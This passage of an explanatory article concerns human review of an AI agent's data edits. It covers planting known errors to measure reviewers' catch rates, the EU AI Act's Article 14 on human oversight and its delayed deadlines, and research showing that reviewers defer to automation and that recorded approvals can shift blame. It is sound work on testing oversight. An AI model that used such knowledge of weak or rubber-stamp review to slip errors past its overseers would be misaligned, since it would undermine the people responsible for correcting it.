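A company needs fewer planted errors to answer simpler questions. A reviewer who normally catches 60% of errors has only a 1% chance of missing five in a row, so five straight misses are a strong sign that the reviewer has stopped looking. A reviewer who catches 14 out of 14 very probably has a catch rate above 80%. A company can also estimate the team's average catch rate by planting ten errors for each of ten reviewers, though it could fail to notice one person who approves everything if it looks only at the average.

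All these figures assume that the planted errors are about equally hard to find. If half of them are misspellings and half are plausible wrong countries, a catch rate of 60% could mean that reviewers find every misspelling but only one wrong country in five. The company should report the two kinds separately, which doubles the number of planted errors it needs.

Planting errors can also change the catch rate it is meant to measure. Adding 30 planted errors to a batch with 30 real ones nearly doubles the share of wrong edits, and people catch a larger share of errors when errors are more common. That is useful while the test lasts, but the measured rate may overstate how well reviewers do in a month without planted errors. Reviewers may also learn to recognise the planted errors, or assume that an alarming edit is only a test. They will probably accept the practice more readily if the company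 tells them about it in advance and uses the results to reduce their workload before it disciplines anyone.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, a legal category that includes some systems used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, providers must supply these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, detect malfunctions and "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on their output, which the Act calls automation bias.

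These rules don't apply yet. They were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending regulation extended the deadlines and entered into force on 27 July 2026. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* gives the new date for Annex III systems as 2 December 2027. The date for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, is 2 August 2028.

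In the same regulation, the European Union left the wording of Article 14 unchanged but allowed the European Commission to limit this and other requirements for AI in some products, if existing product law protects people at least as well.

Article 14 would not normally cover an agent that tidies addresses in a customer table, but it might cover one that edits the records a bank uses to score loan applicants, depending on the agent's exact role.

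The article requires awareness of automation bias, but the evidence above suggests that awareness is a weak remedy. Skitka's students still followed 43% of the wrong directions after learning about the bias. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines who is responsible for enabling awareness. The duty falls on providers, the companies that develop the systems, although the organisations using them control much of the reviewers' workload and working conditions. The paper's abstract concludes that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias, and notes that the duty is hard to enforce.

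Article 14 is much more specific about remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it. *EU AI Act Human Oversight* says that a countersignature is not enough, which fits the evidence on second reviewers. The law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

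### Does a recorded approval show oversight or shift the blame?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies that require or encourage people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies expect, citing evidence that they often defer to bad advice and override good advice. The policies can therefore make a faulty system look acceptable without making it safer. They also let agencies and software companies shift responsibility to the officials overseeing the algorithms.

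For the customer table, the log would record which manager approved "France", but not who bought the agent, set the workload or left the state column out of the preview.

Johannes Walter, a researcher at the economics institute ZEW, similarly complained in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea." Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review before they begin. Green proposes these requirements instead of having governments simply remove the people.

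Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, proposes designing institutions to make oversight work by treating overseers with some distrust, for example by requiring them to justify their decisions and by having several people decide together. The experiments on accountability and second reviewers suggest that both measures can help, but only if the justifications are more than a formality and people form their views separately.

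Another reply is that regulators can test oversight instead of assuming that it works or fails. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes possible tests, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on how effective the oversight is. An experiment is needed to show whether people press a "refuse" button when they should, because a checklist can only confirm that the button exists. This reply is close to Green's own demand for evidence, so the disagreement is about how often oversight would pass such tests.

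How well people review changes probably depends on the task. Reviewers can look up the right answer for many edits to shared data, but not for some of Green's examples, such as deciding whether a defendant is likely to reoffend. Reviewers can do reasonably well when they have the right facts in front of them, as in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

Kupfer and colleagues explain that the EU's data protection regulation gives people a right not to be subject to a decision with legal effects "based solely on automated processing". They cite the view that a person must actively assess the decision, not just passively approve it. On that view, a recorded approval alone would not be enough for a company to prove that a person was sufficiently involved.

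For a recorded approval to count as evidence of oversight, the company should also record what the reviewer could see, how many other edits were waiting, and how many recent planted errors the reviewer had caught. If the manager had caught two of the last 20 planted errors and the company had kept sending 1,000 edits a day, the approval of "France" would be stronger evidence against the company than against the manager.
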